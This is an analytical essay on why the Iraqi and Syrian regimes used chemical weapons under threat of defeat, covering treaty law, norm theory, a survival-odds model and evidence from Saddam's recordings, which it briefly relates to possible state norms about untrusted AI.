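# Chemical weapons use by threatened regimes in Iraq and Syria, and its bearing on norms about AI

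## The ban on chemical weapons and the two wars in which it was broken

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to kill, injure or incapacitate people through its poisonous effect. An international treaty has outlawed their use in war since the 1920s, and most governments have complied. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Syria under Bashar al-Assad did not. Iraqi forces used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurds during the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, and Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine in the civil war that began in 2011. Both rulers had good reason, for years at a time, to fear losing power.

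That fear may explain why Saddam and Assad used gas, but they might have used it anyway, because it helped them in the fighting and outsiders did little to punish it. The question matters to people concerned with AI because states may come to share a norm against handing power to untrusted AI, meaning systems whose operators cannot verify that the systems will keep acting as intended once they have power. A government that is losing a war might have the most to gain from breaking such a norm.

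### What the treaties forbid

Diplomats signed the Geneva Protocol, the older of the two treaties that matter here, on 17 June 1925, and it came into force in 1928. Its forerunner, the Hague Declaration of 1899, banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. The political scientist Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, thinks the delegates found that ban easy to accept because nobody yet had the weapon. The ban did not stop the armies of the First World War from using gas on a scale that no war has matched since.

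The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their development, production or storage. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, finds further gaps in the clause by which the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". That wording makes the Protocol a contract, so a state that suffers a gas attack may answer in kind. The parties also owe restraint only to one another, not to states that never joined, colonies or insurgent groups. Many governments made these limits explicit through reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), judges that this left only an agreement not to use gas first. The Protocol also set up no inspectorate to check compliance.

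The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, closed most of these gaps. Its members may not develop, make, acquire, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare and destroy any they have, along with the factories, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that any member that doubts another can also request a surprise inspection, which the other may not refuse. No member requested one of Syria during its civil war. Each state makes its promise separately and "never under any circumstances", a phrase that Zanders contrasts with the contract of 1925. An enemy's use of gas no longer releases a state from its promise, and neither does the prospect of defeat.

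The CWC also defines chemical weapons by purpose. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The relevant chemical in Syria was chlorine. A waterworks may keep chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town. A government can therefore hand over all its declared chemical weapons and still lawfully own a chemical that it could use as one.

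Three types of agent recur in the two wars. Blister agents such as mustard gas burn the skin, eyes and airways, and injure many more people than they kill. Nerve agents such as sarin and tabun overstimulate the muscles and glands, and higher doses cause seizures, paralysis and death, often quickly. Chlorine damages the lungs, which fill with fluid until the victim chokes.

The Geneva Protocol prohibited Iraq from using gas against Iran. Iraq joined the Protocol in 1931 but reserved the right to ignore it toward states outside the treaty and toward enemies who broke it. Neither exception applied, because Iran had been a party without reservations since 1929 and Iraq used gas first. The CWC did not yet exist, so owning the stockpile broke neither treaty. OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) lists 12 February 2009 as the date the CWC took effect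 for Iraq, almost six years after Saddam fell.

Syria joined the Protocol on 17 December 1968, with one reservation, which concerned the non-recognition of Israel. It stayed out of the CWC for two decades. According to Price, Syria and the other Middle Eastern holdouts claimed a right to keep their chemical arsenals as a deterrent until the whole region, including Israel, gave up weapons of mass destruction. When sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs outside Damascus, on 21 August 2013, Syria was a party only to the Protocol, which NTI reads as implicitly excluding civil wars.

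That did not make the attack lawful. Most governments and legal scholars, Zanders notes, regard the ban as part of customary international law, which binds every state through settled practice, whether or not it has signed a treaty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held in 1995, in the Tadić case, that the ban extends to civil wars. Still, a government can contest a customary rule more easily than a treaty it has joined. Syria lost that room for argument within weeks. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Russia took up the idea of Syrian disarmament to avert an American strike, and Syria agreed to join the CWC, which took effect for it on 14 October 2013. It is fair to say that both regimes broke a ban that bound them, though Syria's obligation became much firmer partway through the war, and Assad's forces kept using gas afterwards.

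### Law, norm and taboo

A rule's legal standing is separate from its influence on the people who might break it. A law here means a rule that states have accepted as binding, by treaty or by custom. A norm is a shared standard of what states may and may not do, and it can hold even when some states break it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, an account of how the use of nuclear weapons became unacceptable, Tannenwald (2005) stresses that a norm consists in what people believe about an act, not in how often anyone commits it. The historical record is therefore hard to interpret, because the norm can survive a gas attack, and states may go forty years without one for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

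A taboo is a norm so strong that most actors treat breaking it as unthinkable instead of weighing the costs and benefits. Tannenwald describes a "bright line" that, once crossed, immediately puts an actor in a new situation with consequences nobody can foresee.

Norms against weapons often differ from the law. Tannenwald finds a taboo on using nuclear weapons, although when she wrote no treaty explicitly banned their use, and the United States and other nuclear powers had consistently voted against UN resolutions that called it illegal. Price points out that napalm falls outside the legal definition of a chemical weapon, yet it has largely disappeared from battlefields since the controversies over Vietnam. In the 1980s, by contrast, the law clearly prohibited Iraq and Iran from using gas against each other, but the Reagan administration played down the Iraqi attacks. Price thinks a norm lasts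 only if somebody upholds it when others violate it.

Price calls the ban on chemical weapons a taboo, which seems right for most governments. But he explains the exceptions by saying that some rulers still see a tactical use for gas in certain situations, although the political damage from using it has grown. A taboo is supposed to prevent rulers from weighing the two at all. For Saddam and Assad, then, the ban may never have been more than a norm, one consideration among others, and in that case it makes sense to ask what they weighed against it. Whether their conduct weakened the ban for everybody else is disputed. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argues that on the whole it did not, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes a ban that is eroding fast.

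### The two wars

Saddam invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, while its armed forces were in disarray after the 1979 revolution. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iraq vii. Iran-Iraq War* lists among his motives the Shatt al-Arab, the river on the southern border, and the fear that the revolution would spread to Iraq's Shia majority. He planned a limited war that would end before winter. His troops took the port of Khorramshahr in October and then stalled. Iran slowly pushed them back, retook Khorramshahr on 24 May 1982, and rejected the ceasefire that Iraq proposed in June. Its leaders wanted Saddam punished, and Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, writes that they had long vowed to fight until his government collapsed. For most of the next six years Iran attacked and Iraq defended. In early 1986 Iranian forces captured the al-Faw peninsula,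 at Iraq's southern tip, and pressed toward Basra, the main city of the south. Asadzade writes that Iraq began using gas systematically during these years of Iranian advance, after some scattered early attacks, and escalated again in 1988, when its own army was advancing. Iraq recaptured al-Faw in 36 hours that April and had regained its other losses by July. Iran then accepted the UN's ceasefire resolution, and the fighting stopped on 20 August 1988 with the border roughly where it had started. Saddam remained in power until the American-led invasion of 2003.

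In Syria the threat came from inside the country. Protests against Assad's rule spread in March 2011, security forces fired on the protesters, and by the end of the year deserters and armed civilians were fighting the army. In July 2012 rebels entered Aleppo, the largest city, and a bomb in Damascus killed the defence minister and Assad's brother-in-law. The prime minister defected in August. In March 2013 Raqqa became the first provincial capital to fall. Fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement allied with Iran, helped Assad win back some territory that summer, but in the spring of 2015 he lost the city of Idlib to rebels and Palmyra to the jihadist group Islamic State. In July he publicly admitted that his army was short of men. Russian air strikes, which began on 30 September 2015, turned the war in his favour. The regime retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016 and Ghouta in April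 2018, and by 2020 it held most of the country and the front lines barely moved. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December, while Assad fled to Moscow.

### What counts as existential pressure

Existential pressure is a military situation in which the rulers face a serious chance of losing power. It is hard to know when rulers are in this situation, and the evidence has to come from something other than the chemical attack itself. Inferring a regime's desperation from a sarin attack and then using that desperation to explain the attack is circular, and the same reasoning would fit any gas attack.

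An outsider can check four signs that a regime is under threat, none of which depends on its use of gas: loss of territory, enemy forces threatening the capital, defections by soldiers and officials, and enemy demands for the ruler's removal. Syria showed all four in the second half of 2012. Rebels held suburbs of Damascus, a prime minister had changed sides, and both the opposition and the American president had called on Assad to go. Iraq's case is more mixed. By June 1982 Saddam had lost nearly everything he had conquered but very little of Iraq itself, and Iranian troops never came close to taking Baghdad. The danger came from Iran's threat to Basra and its refusal of any settlement that left him in office.

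The signs of pressure also change at different speeds. An Iranian leader demanded Saddam's removal as early as March 1981, when Iraqi troops were still deep inside Iran, and Tehran had not formally dropped that aim in the spring of 1988, when Iraq was winning. The demand alone would suggest that Iraq was under constant pressure for seven years. August 2013 in Syria is hard to classify for another reason, because the regime had just retaken ground elsewhere but rebels were dug in a few miles from the presidential palace. Pressure therefore has to be assessed month by month, and sometimes separately for each front. Even then, the signs show how much danger an outsider would have seen, and a ruler may have felt safer or less safe than he was.

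The last ambiguity is whether the threat is to the state, the regime or the ruler. A state can lose a war, a regime can fall, and a ruler can lose his freedom or his life, but any of these can happen without the others. Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, but Saddam stayed in office. His regime fell in 2003, and the new Iraqi government hanged him three years later. Assad's regime collapsed in 2024, but Syria is still a state and Assad escaped.

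Rulers have an obvious interest in blurring the three, and a 1996 World Court opinion on nuclear weapons gave them some encouragement. The court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but, as Tannenwald records, could not say definitively whether that held in extreme self-defence, when the survival of the state was at stake. The CWC makes no such exception for chemical weapons. Even the court's doubt concerned only the survival of a state, whereas for most of both wars Saddam and Assad stood to lose their own rule.

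## Theories of why a threatened regime would use a banned weapon

Five theories could explain why a ruler in Saddam's or Assad's position would use gas. He may gamble because he expects to lose anyway. He may fear his enemies at home more than disapproval abroad, find gas useful, or expect no serious punishment. The norm against chemical weapons may also be weak in the kind of war he is fighting. Several theories can apply to the same attack, but they lead to different predictions about when a regime uses gas, against whom and on what scale.

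### Gambling for resurrection

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" comes from research on why leaders keep fighting wars they are losing. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) start from the problem that a leader knows more about a foreign conflict than his voters or other backers do. They cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision, so they have to judge him by the outcome. Removing leaders who fail discourages reckless wars. But a leader who is already failing will lose office if he makes peace, so he continues a war that his backers would end if they knew what he knows.

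Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can be tempted to gamble even when everybody knows how the war is going. In their model, the leader cares only about staying in office. Suppose, to simplify, that he needs to end the war with at least 50 points out of 100, and that his current strategy will give him 40. He could switch to a strategy that yields 60 points two times in three and nothing otherwise. The average is still 40, so his country should expect no better result, but his chance of keeping office rises from zero to two in three. A leader already on course for 60 points would avoid the same gamble. A cautious leader can therefore become reckless when he starts losing, without any change in his temperament.

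Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany's decision, on 9 January 1917, to launch unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany had tried it in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times when neutral countries, above all the United States, protested and threatened to retaliate. By the end of 1916 its leaders thought they would lose a long war, and they feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong about the submarines. The Admiralty replied by asking where he expected to be in the autumn without them. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and the German monarchy fell the following year. The American threat had deterred Germany until its leaders came to expect defeat. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that this single case cannot replace a test across many wars.

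Both models concern war in general, so applying them to gas takes a further step. Goemans and Fey mention a new weapon as one way for a leader to add risk. Gas is a gamble in this sense if it might halt an enemy offensive but might also bring a foreign army into the war. A ruler who is confident that gas will work and that outsiders will do little is not gambling.

Desperation may also lead governments to break other rules of war. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an article in *International Security*, attributes attacks on civilians partly to states' desperation to win long wars of attrition and save lives on their own side. The other cause it gives is the intention to conquer and annex territory, which a state can have without being in danger.

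### Regime security

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that fear of coups, insurgencies and rivals at home also influences authoritarian rulers' decisions to acquire and use chemical weapons. Much of the writing on these weapons assumes that governments want them because of threats from other states. Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013) carries his summary of the theory, which he calls regime security and illustrates with South Africa and Iraq. He warns that governments that overlook domestic threats may choose the wrong way to deter such a ruler. Trade sanctions, for example, may do little to deter a ruler who expects rebels to overthrow him.

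Gas can appeal to a government fighting its own people. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, notes that rebels can seldom retaliate with gas, that an army short of soldiers can use gas in their place, and that a government can hope to keep the attacks secret. The white minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa set up chemical and biological programmes for assassinations, sabotage and operations against African nationalist fighters. They wound these programmes down as majority rule approached, partly because they did not want their successors to have the weapons.

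Fear of a coup can also make a ruler more dependent on banned weapons. Quinlivan (1999) studied how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept their own armed forces from overthrowing them, a practice called coup-proofing, and considered how it reduces an army's fighting power. A ruler who has weakened his army this way may later need banned weapons to compensate.

The evidence on why states acquire chemical weapons only partly supports Koblentz. Poor Toulabi compared 14 cases between 1946 and 2010 in which a state began to pursue chemical weapons. In eight, including Iraq and Syria, the state faced a long-standing rival that already had them. High domestic unrest fitted four cases, including Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile. Iraq and Syria may therefore have wanted gas because of foreign enemies and found a domestic use for it later. The comparison cannot show whether they did, because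 it covers the pursuit and possession of the weapons, not their use.

Koblentz's theory applies most directly to Assad's war and to Saddam's attacks on the Kurds. Iran was a foreign enemy, but it wanted Saddam removed, so the war threatened his regime as well as Iraq's borders.

### Military utility

A ruler may use a banned weapon because he thinks it works, even if he is not desperate. O'Brien and Stein (2018), in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons*, argue that Assad's government treated gas as an ordinary part of its arsenal. Gas made up for weaknesses in his army and suited a strategy of punishing the population wherever rebels were active. Because Russian forces were present, any American strike would probably be small. O'Brien and Stein were answering people who denied the attacks by arguing that a winning regime had no reason to use gas. Three of the four attacks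 they list took place in 2017 and 2018, when Assad was winning.

Other researchers doubt that gas helped Assad much. Geoffrey Chapman, Hassan Elbahtimy and Susan Martin studied the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta and a 2014 chlorine attack on the Hama plains. According to Kosal (2019), in *Article Review 114*, they found that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a strong reaction abroad. Kosal then asks why states have started using chemical weapons again.

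Assad may have been wrong about what gas could do, since he had to decide before seeing the results that analysts judge by. But a mistake explains one attack better than it explains several years of them. By 2017 he had plenty of experience with gas, which had presumably taught him either that using it helped him somewhat or that it did him little harm.

### Failed deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment. If deterrence normally stops rulers from using gas, then their wish to use it may be fairly constant while the punishment they expect changes. The threat can fail because the ruler does not believe it, or because he believes it and accepts the punishment.

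*The Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), a Political Violence at a Glance blog post from the month after the Ghouta attack, suggests that Assad used gas to find out how committed the United States was. It predicted that he would not use gas again, because he had learned what he wanted to know and gas would not help him win. The prediction was wrong. A ruler who tests a threat and finds it weak has reason to keep using the weapon if he gains anything from it.

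Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf put more weight on the regime's willingness to risk punishment in their 2025 book on the attempts to coerce Syria. According to Quillen's (2026) summary in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, they argue that Assad feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike, so a more credible American threat would not have been enough to deter him. This explanation of why deterrence failed is very close to gambling for resurrection. Quillen objects that the book sometimes seems to infer from a sarin attack that Assad must have felt threatened.

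### Norms

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald start with the opposite question of why armies use gas so seldom. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because France did not use gas in Algeria and the United States did not use it against Japanese troops dug into the Pacific islands, although neither had to fear retaliation in kind. Military staffs have also often judged that gas would help in some circumstances, so doubts about its usefulness are not a full explanation either. Historians point out that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald reply that legal and moral opposition was a main reason those armies had never adopted gas as a standard weapon.

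Price and Tannenwald think the ban on chemical weapons has been weaker outside wars between states that regard each other as civilised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, arguing that the Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, but the European powers fought each other without it a few years later. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same distinction in July 1988 when he defended his government's attacks, telling his critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

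Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Even then, its leaders said they supported the general rule against it and were exercising a right to defend their homeland. Price uses such justifications, and other governments' responses, as evidence of whether a norm still holds.

The plea of self-defence makes it hard to separate the influence of norms from that of desperation. If rulers and their audiences think of gas as a last resort, the norm has an unofficial exception for regimes in danger, so it restrains a threatened ruler less just when he has more to gain from using gas. Denials are ambiguous too, because a ruler who cares nothing for the norm but wants to avoid air strikes will also deny that he used gas.

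### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps show when desperation should affect a regime's decision to use a banned weapon. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the odds that Saddam or Assad faced.

Suppose that staying in power is worth V to a ruler and that losing it is worth nothing. His chance of survival is s0 without gas and s1 with it. If he uses gas and survives, he pays a penalty C, such as sanctions or isolation. Without gas he can expect s0 × V, and with it s1 × (V − C). Gas pays when the second amount is larger, which works out as

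C/V < 1 − s0/s1

If using gas would raise a secure ruler's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.95, he will use it only if the penalty is below about 5% of what his rule is worth to him. If it would raise the chance of a ruler close to defeat from 0.05 to 0.10, he will tolerate a penalty of up to 50% of that value. Both gain five percentage points, but a ruler faces the penalty only if he survives, which is almost certain for the secure ruler and has a one-in-ten chance for the threatened one.

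If gas does not raise the chance of survival, the right-hand side is zero, and even the most desperate ruler will not accept any penalty for using it. Desperation therefore matters only if the ruler expects the weapon to help him survive. This is not quite the same as expecting it to improve the average result of the war, as the gamble in Goemans and Fey's model shows.

The fall of Assad illustrates this. He did not use gas as the rebels approached Damascus in late 2024, and Quillen considers this a fundamental challenge to the claim that he had used it to survive. Moran, Bowen and Knopf answer that his army was too weak, and collapsed too quickly, for him to respond. In the model, this would mean that s1 was no higher than s0. Their answer is plausible, but anyone could explain any case of restraint this way afterwards, so it needs separate evidence about the state of his forces.

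So far only survivors pay. Suppose there is also a penalty L for rulers who use gas and lose, such as a trial or the loss of a safe place of exile. Gas now pays when

s1 × C + (1 − s1) × L < (s1 − s0) × V

If C is zero, the ruler whose chance would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 decides against using gas once L exceeds about 0.056V, because he will probably lose and incur the penalty. The secure ruler is much less likely to incur it, so L would have to exceed V to deter him. The table gives the largest penalty at which using gas is still worthwhile.

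| Who pays the penalty | Survival chance rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Survival chance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a user who survives | 0.053V | 0.50V |
| Only a user who loses | 1.00V | 0.056V |
| Every user, whether he survives or loses | 0.05V | 0.05V |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. When the penalty is the same whatever happens to the ruler, desperation makes no difference.

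This is why the timing of punishment matters. A ruler who expects to fall within months can ignore sanctions that take years to hurt, because they mostly penalize rulers who survive. Punishment that arrives within days reaches him before the war is decided, so he has to count it in full. A trial after defeat weighs most on the ruler most likely to be defeated, provided that it would make his situation worse. Goemans and Fey suggest that leaders who fall after a total defeat may meet a much worse fate than those who fall after a moderate one. If a ruler already expects his enemies to kill him, a trial adds very little, so L is close to zero. L is larger for a ruler who has somewhere to flee and might lose that refuge by using gas.

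### What the model leaves out

The ruler in the model would use gas whenever it was to their advantage. Some rulers would refuse on moral grounds, without weighing the advantages at all. A taboo is supposed to work this way, and no choice of C or L represents it well.

The model also treats the regime as one person. A ruler needs officers to pass on his orders and crews to carry them out, and their interests differ from his. An officer may be able to save himself by defecting, and a charge of having used gas could ruin that chance, so he may refuse the order or delay until it no longer matters. A local commander may also use gas without asking, because he is about to lose his own position even though the regime is safe. In that case, the danger to the ruler would explain little about the attack.

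Rulers can also misjudge the odds. A ruler who wrongly believes that gas will raise his chance from 0.05 to 0.10 will accept a penalty of up to half of V and gain nothing. Such errors seem likely in a regime whose officials are afraid to report bad news.

Finally, punishment can reduce a ruler's chance of survival. Suppose that using gas leads to a foreign intervention that halves this chance. The secure ruler's chance drops from 0.95 to 0.475, while the threatened ruler's drops from 0.10 to 0.05, which is what it would have been without gas. To deter the threatened ruler, the intervention has to more than halve his chance. Moran, Bowen and Knopf take a similar view of Syria. They think the United States would have had more success if it had threatened Assad's hold on power, but they add that he also needed some assurance that he could keep power if he complied.

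### Telling the explanations apart

Neither the theories nor the model fixes exactly what an attack should look like, but each explanation makes some patterns more likely than others.

| Explanation | Timing | Target | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling for resurrection | When defeat looks likely and other means have failed | Whichever enemy most threatens the ruler | Large enough to change the course of the war |
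| Regime security | During revolts or other domestic threats, even if the borders are quiet | Domestic opponents and the communities that support them | Enough to frighten opponents, and possibly small and secret |
| Military utility | Whenever gas helps, in advance as well as retreat | Enemies that ordinary weapons cannot easily defeat | Regular use that grows with supplies and experience |
| Failed deterrence | After outsiders fail to enforce a threat, with pauses after real punishment | Enemies whose allies will not retaliate | Small at first, then larger until somebody responds |
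| Norms | When the ruler can plead necessity or expects others to look away | People whom the ruler or outsiders regard as beyond the rules | Small enough to deny |

A losing regime might use gas out of desperation, or because an army in retreat has more occasions on which gas might help. Its gas attacks therefore do not prove desperation. If desperation matters apart from military utility, a threatened ruler should risk penalties that a secure ruler would refuse for the same military gain. Attacks by an advancing army count against desperation, unless the ruler had reason to think the advance might soon collapse.

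The effect of deterrence is easiest to isolate when the outside threat changes but the battlefield does not. If attacks stop after an air strike while the front line stays where it was, fear of punishment is the most likely reason. The scale of the first attacks is also evidence of motive. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* predicts that violators will test the norm by escalating gradually, starting with riot-control agents, but a ruler gambling to save himself has no time to do that.

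The effect of the norm against chemical weapons is harder to isolate because it rarely works alone. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* attributes restraint to taboos, norms, deterrence and lack of benefit, and notes that these often reinforce one another. For example, a ruler may think gas is useless partly because the ban kept his army from training with it. The dates and places of attacks are not enough to separate these reasons, which requires evidence of what rulers and their commanders said to each other before they gave the order.

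## Iraqi records and UN investigations of the war with Iran

The forces that overthrew Saddam in 2003 captured government files and recordings of his meetings. On several of the recordings, he and his advisers discuss when to use gas and against whom. UN specialists had also examined victims and unexploded bombs during the war with Iran.

### What the records can reveal about motive

*A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts from the recordings. These are the best evidence of motive, because Saddam was talking privately to men who already knew about the gas. But Iraqi officials hid and destroyed papers about their banned weapons between 1991 and 2003, and Woods and colleagues believe only a tiny fraction survived. Saddam's advisers also had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear, as he complained to air force officers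 in July 1984.

A recording is easy to misread out of context. At a trial in Baghdad in January 2007, prosecutors played a tape on which Saddam discusses how many people gas can kill. According to Arab News' *Tapes Incriminate 'Chemical Ali'* (2007), he was talking about the Kurds. Woods and colleagues place what appears to be the same exchange in a discussion of Iran on 6 March 1987.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched for banned weapons and questioned Saddam and his ministers in prison. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who directed the search on behalf of the head of American intelligence, published its findings. The prisoners expected to stand trial, and according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the findings on Saddam's aims, many blamed people who were dead or out of reach. Ali Hassan al-Majid, the cousin whom Saddam put in charge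 of the north, talked colourfully but admitted nothing. The interviews also took place some twenty years after Iraq first used gas. They are better evidence of what Saddam came to believe about gas than of why he started using it.

Declassified American documents mainly show what the US government knew and when. The UN teams could identify the chemicals that had injured people, though sarin and tabun had often dispersed before the teams arrived. Neither the Americans nor the UN teams were present when Iraqi leaders made their decisions, so they could only infer the reasons.

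### A programme older than the crisis

Iraq wanted chemical weapons long before Iran threatened to overthrow Saddam. According to the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, army officers got permission to make small amounts in 1971, and the intelligence service took over the work in 1974, using an academic organisation as a front. The government saw Iran and Israel as threats. It closed the front organisation in 1978 because of failure, mismanagement and fraud, but some work continued.

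Iraq's industrial-scale production of chemical weapons dates from 8 June 1981, when the defence ministry launched Project 922. The Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence thinks the war with Iran, and Iraq's failure to win it quickly, prompted the project. Saddam was disappointed then, but not desperate. His troops still held Khorramshahr and would keep it for almost another year.

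Israel may also have been part of the reason, since its aircraft had destroyed Osirak, Iraq's nuclear reactor, the day before. Such a programme takes longer than a day to plan, so the raid cannot have been the original cause. But on a tape from later that year, Saddam predicts that Iraq's enemies will one day attack Baghdad with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He wanted something to deter them. Existential pressure can therefore help explain why Iraq used gas, but not why it had gas in the first place.

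The build-up also complicates the question of motive, because supply limited how much gas Iraqi forces could use. West German companies built the main plant, supposedly for pesticides. Iraq made 85 tons of mustard agent in 1981 and 1982 combined, 150 tons in 1983, and about 60 tons of tabun in 1984. Iraqi forces would probably have used more gas in 1984 than in 1982 even if the danger to Saddam had stayed the same.

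### The first attacks and the escalation of 1983

Sources disagree about when Iraq first used chemical weapons. The research group MERIP traces Iran's complaints to November 1980, two months after Iraq invaded. Iranian accounts collected in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* put the first attacks in January 1981, but no independent reports appeared for another year and a half. American officials later had intelligence that Iraq used tear gas and skin irritants in July 1982 and lethal agents that October, near Mandali on the border. Iraq's declarations to UN inspectors cover use from 1983 onward. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former army chief of staff who defected, thought Iraq first used them in 1984.

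Part of the disagreement may be over whether tear gas counts, but the date affects the survival explanation. In January 1981 Iraq was occupying Iranian territory, so an attack then would mean that Saddam turned to gas as soon as his offensive stalled. July 1982 fits the explanation much better, because Iran had just refused a ceasefire and carried the war into Iraq. Saddam also faced an assassination attempt in Dujail that year. The early reports are too thin to decide between these dates. Asadzade calls the use of gas in the first two years sporadic and experimental, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more specific claim.

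The record is firmer for the second half of 1983, when Iraqi attacks escalated. In November a State Department official told Secretary of State George Shultz that Iraq appeared to be using gas almost daily. Iran made its first formal allegation at the UN that month. By early 1984 its foreign minister had counted at least 49 attacks, with 109 documented deaths and hundreds wounded.

The danger to Saddam was real by then. Iranian infantry attacked in waves that the smaller Iraqi army struggled to stop. *The Chemical Threat in Iraq's Motives for the Kuwait Invasion* (Zanders, 1995) shows the strain on the country, with military spending rising from 12% of national output in 1981 to 24% in 1983. Still, the escalation in chemical attacks came a full year after Iran crossed the border, and the growth of Iraq's stocks explains that delay better than sudden panic does. The attacks were also modest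 in scale. Iran had every reason to publicise its dead, yet the foreign minister's figures come to about two deaths per attack. A ruler relying entirely on gas would presumably have used more of it, if he had it.

In February 1984, expecting a large Iranian offensive, Iraq publicly warned that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide" and that it possessed this insecticide. Iranian soldiers would almost certainly have understood this as a threat to use gas, though Iraqi diplomats could still deny it. Saddam evidently valued the fear that gas caused. That July he told air force officers that bombing an enemy with a "special" weapon, the Iraqi euphemism for a chemical or biological weapon, might achieve 40% of the desired effect, while holding it up to his face might achieve 60%.

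### Gas as an ordinary weapon

The first UN team visited Iran from 13 to 19 March 1984. According to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, an essay on the Iraqi records, the specialists saw patients with injuries typical of mustard gas, and tests on Iraqi bombs found both mustard and tabun. Tabun is a nerve agent, and Iraq was the first country to use one in battle.

The UN released the team's findings on 26 March. At a meeting the next day, Saddam ordered more gas attacks and proposed using them to train his own army. He wanted some of the strikes close enough to the front for Iraqi soldiers without proper equipment to suffer non-fatal injuries, so that the rest would learn to wear their masks. When an officer suggested using tear gas instead, Saddam refused. Brill's *A New Release from the Saddam Files* describes a later exercise, on 27 June 1985, in which the army gassed one of its own units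 without telling the soldiers at the front. Some of them guessed that the wind had blown Iraqi gas back from the Iranian lines, which had happened often enough to make this plausible.

These plans were partly defensive, because Saddam was preparing his troops for the day when Iran also had gas. But they also suggest that he expected chemical warfare to continue for years, rather than seeing it as a last resort to be used only once.

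In a recording from 1985, Saddam and his generals planned raids on the headquarters of Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. Saddam proposed bombing the headquarters with gas before sending in special forces. Hamid Shaban, the head of the air force, thought the new conventional bombs would make gas unnecessary. Saddam agreed that conventional weapons were better, but he wanted the command to be ready to use the "special arsenal" on any target that was worth it. The published extract shows no sign of a taboo, as nobody mentions the Geneva Protocol or objects on moral grounds.

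Iraq lost al-Faw in early 1986, its worst defeat on its own soil. A second UN team went to Iran in March and found that Iraq was using gas more extensively than in 1984, mostly mustard with some nerve agent. Iranian sources that Asadzade consulted also record a shift to deadlier agents as Iraq's position deteriorated. This period of the war fits the survival explanation best, because the danger and the use of gas increased together.

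However, it is equally consistent with Iraq using gas for its military value. Iraqi commanders were facing massed infantry, against which they thought gas worked best, and Iraq by then had more nerve agent. Woods and colleagues report that Saddam and his advisers thought gas softened up enemy positions, caused disorder behind the front and lowered Iranian morale. An army would want these effects whether or not its ruler was in danger.

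### The debate about Iranian cities

The difference between the two explanations is clearer at a meeting on 6 March 1987. Iran had been attacking toward Basra, and the two countries were bombing each other's towns. An official named Muhammad proposed destroying an important Iranian city with a chemical strike as violent as an atomic bomb, so that nobody there would survive.

Saddam answered that the leadership had already reviewed the idea and more than half of its members had been enthusiastic. The leadership had concluded that gas was a strategic weapon and that it should not rule out using it this way, but the situation did not yet call for it. If the enemy's threat became more serious, for example at Basra, the leadership would reconsider.

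This is the strongest evidence in the published recordings for the survival explanation. Saddam was speaking in private, he had the weapon, and most of his colleagues wanted to use it, but he made the decision depend on how much danger Iraq was in. At least in the published extracts, neither foreign threats nor scruples about killing civilians seem to have restrained him.

But the condition applied only to cities. Iraq was already using gas at the front. Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, Saddam's deputy, pointed out that Iranian soldiers now had masks and were spread out. He wanted to use gas sparingly against them so that Iraq would have enough for a strategic strike if it ever needed one. Saddam reminded him that nobody could use chemical weapons without his order.

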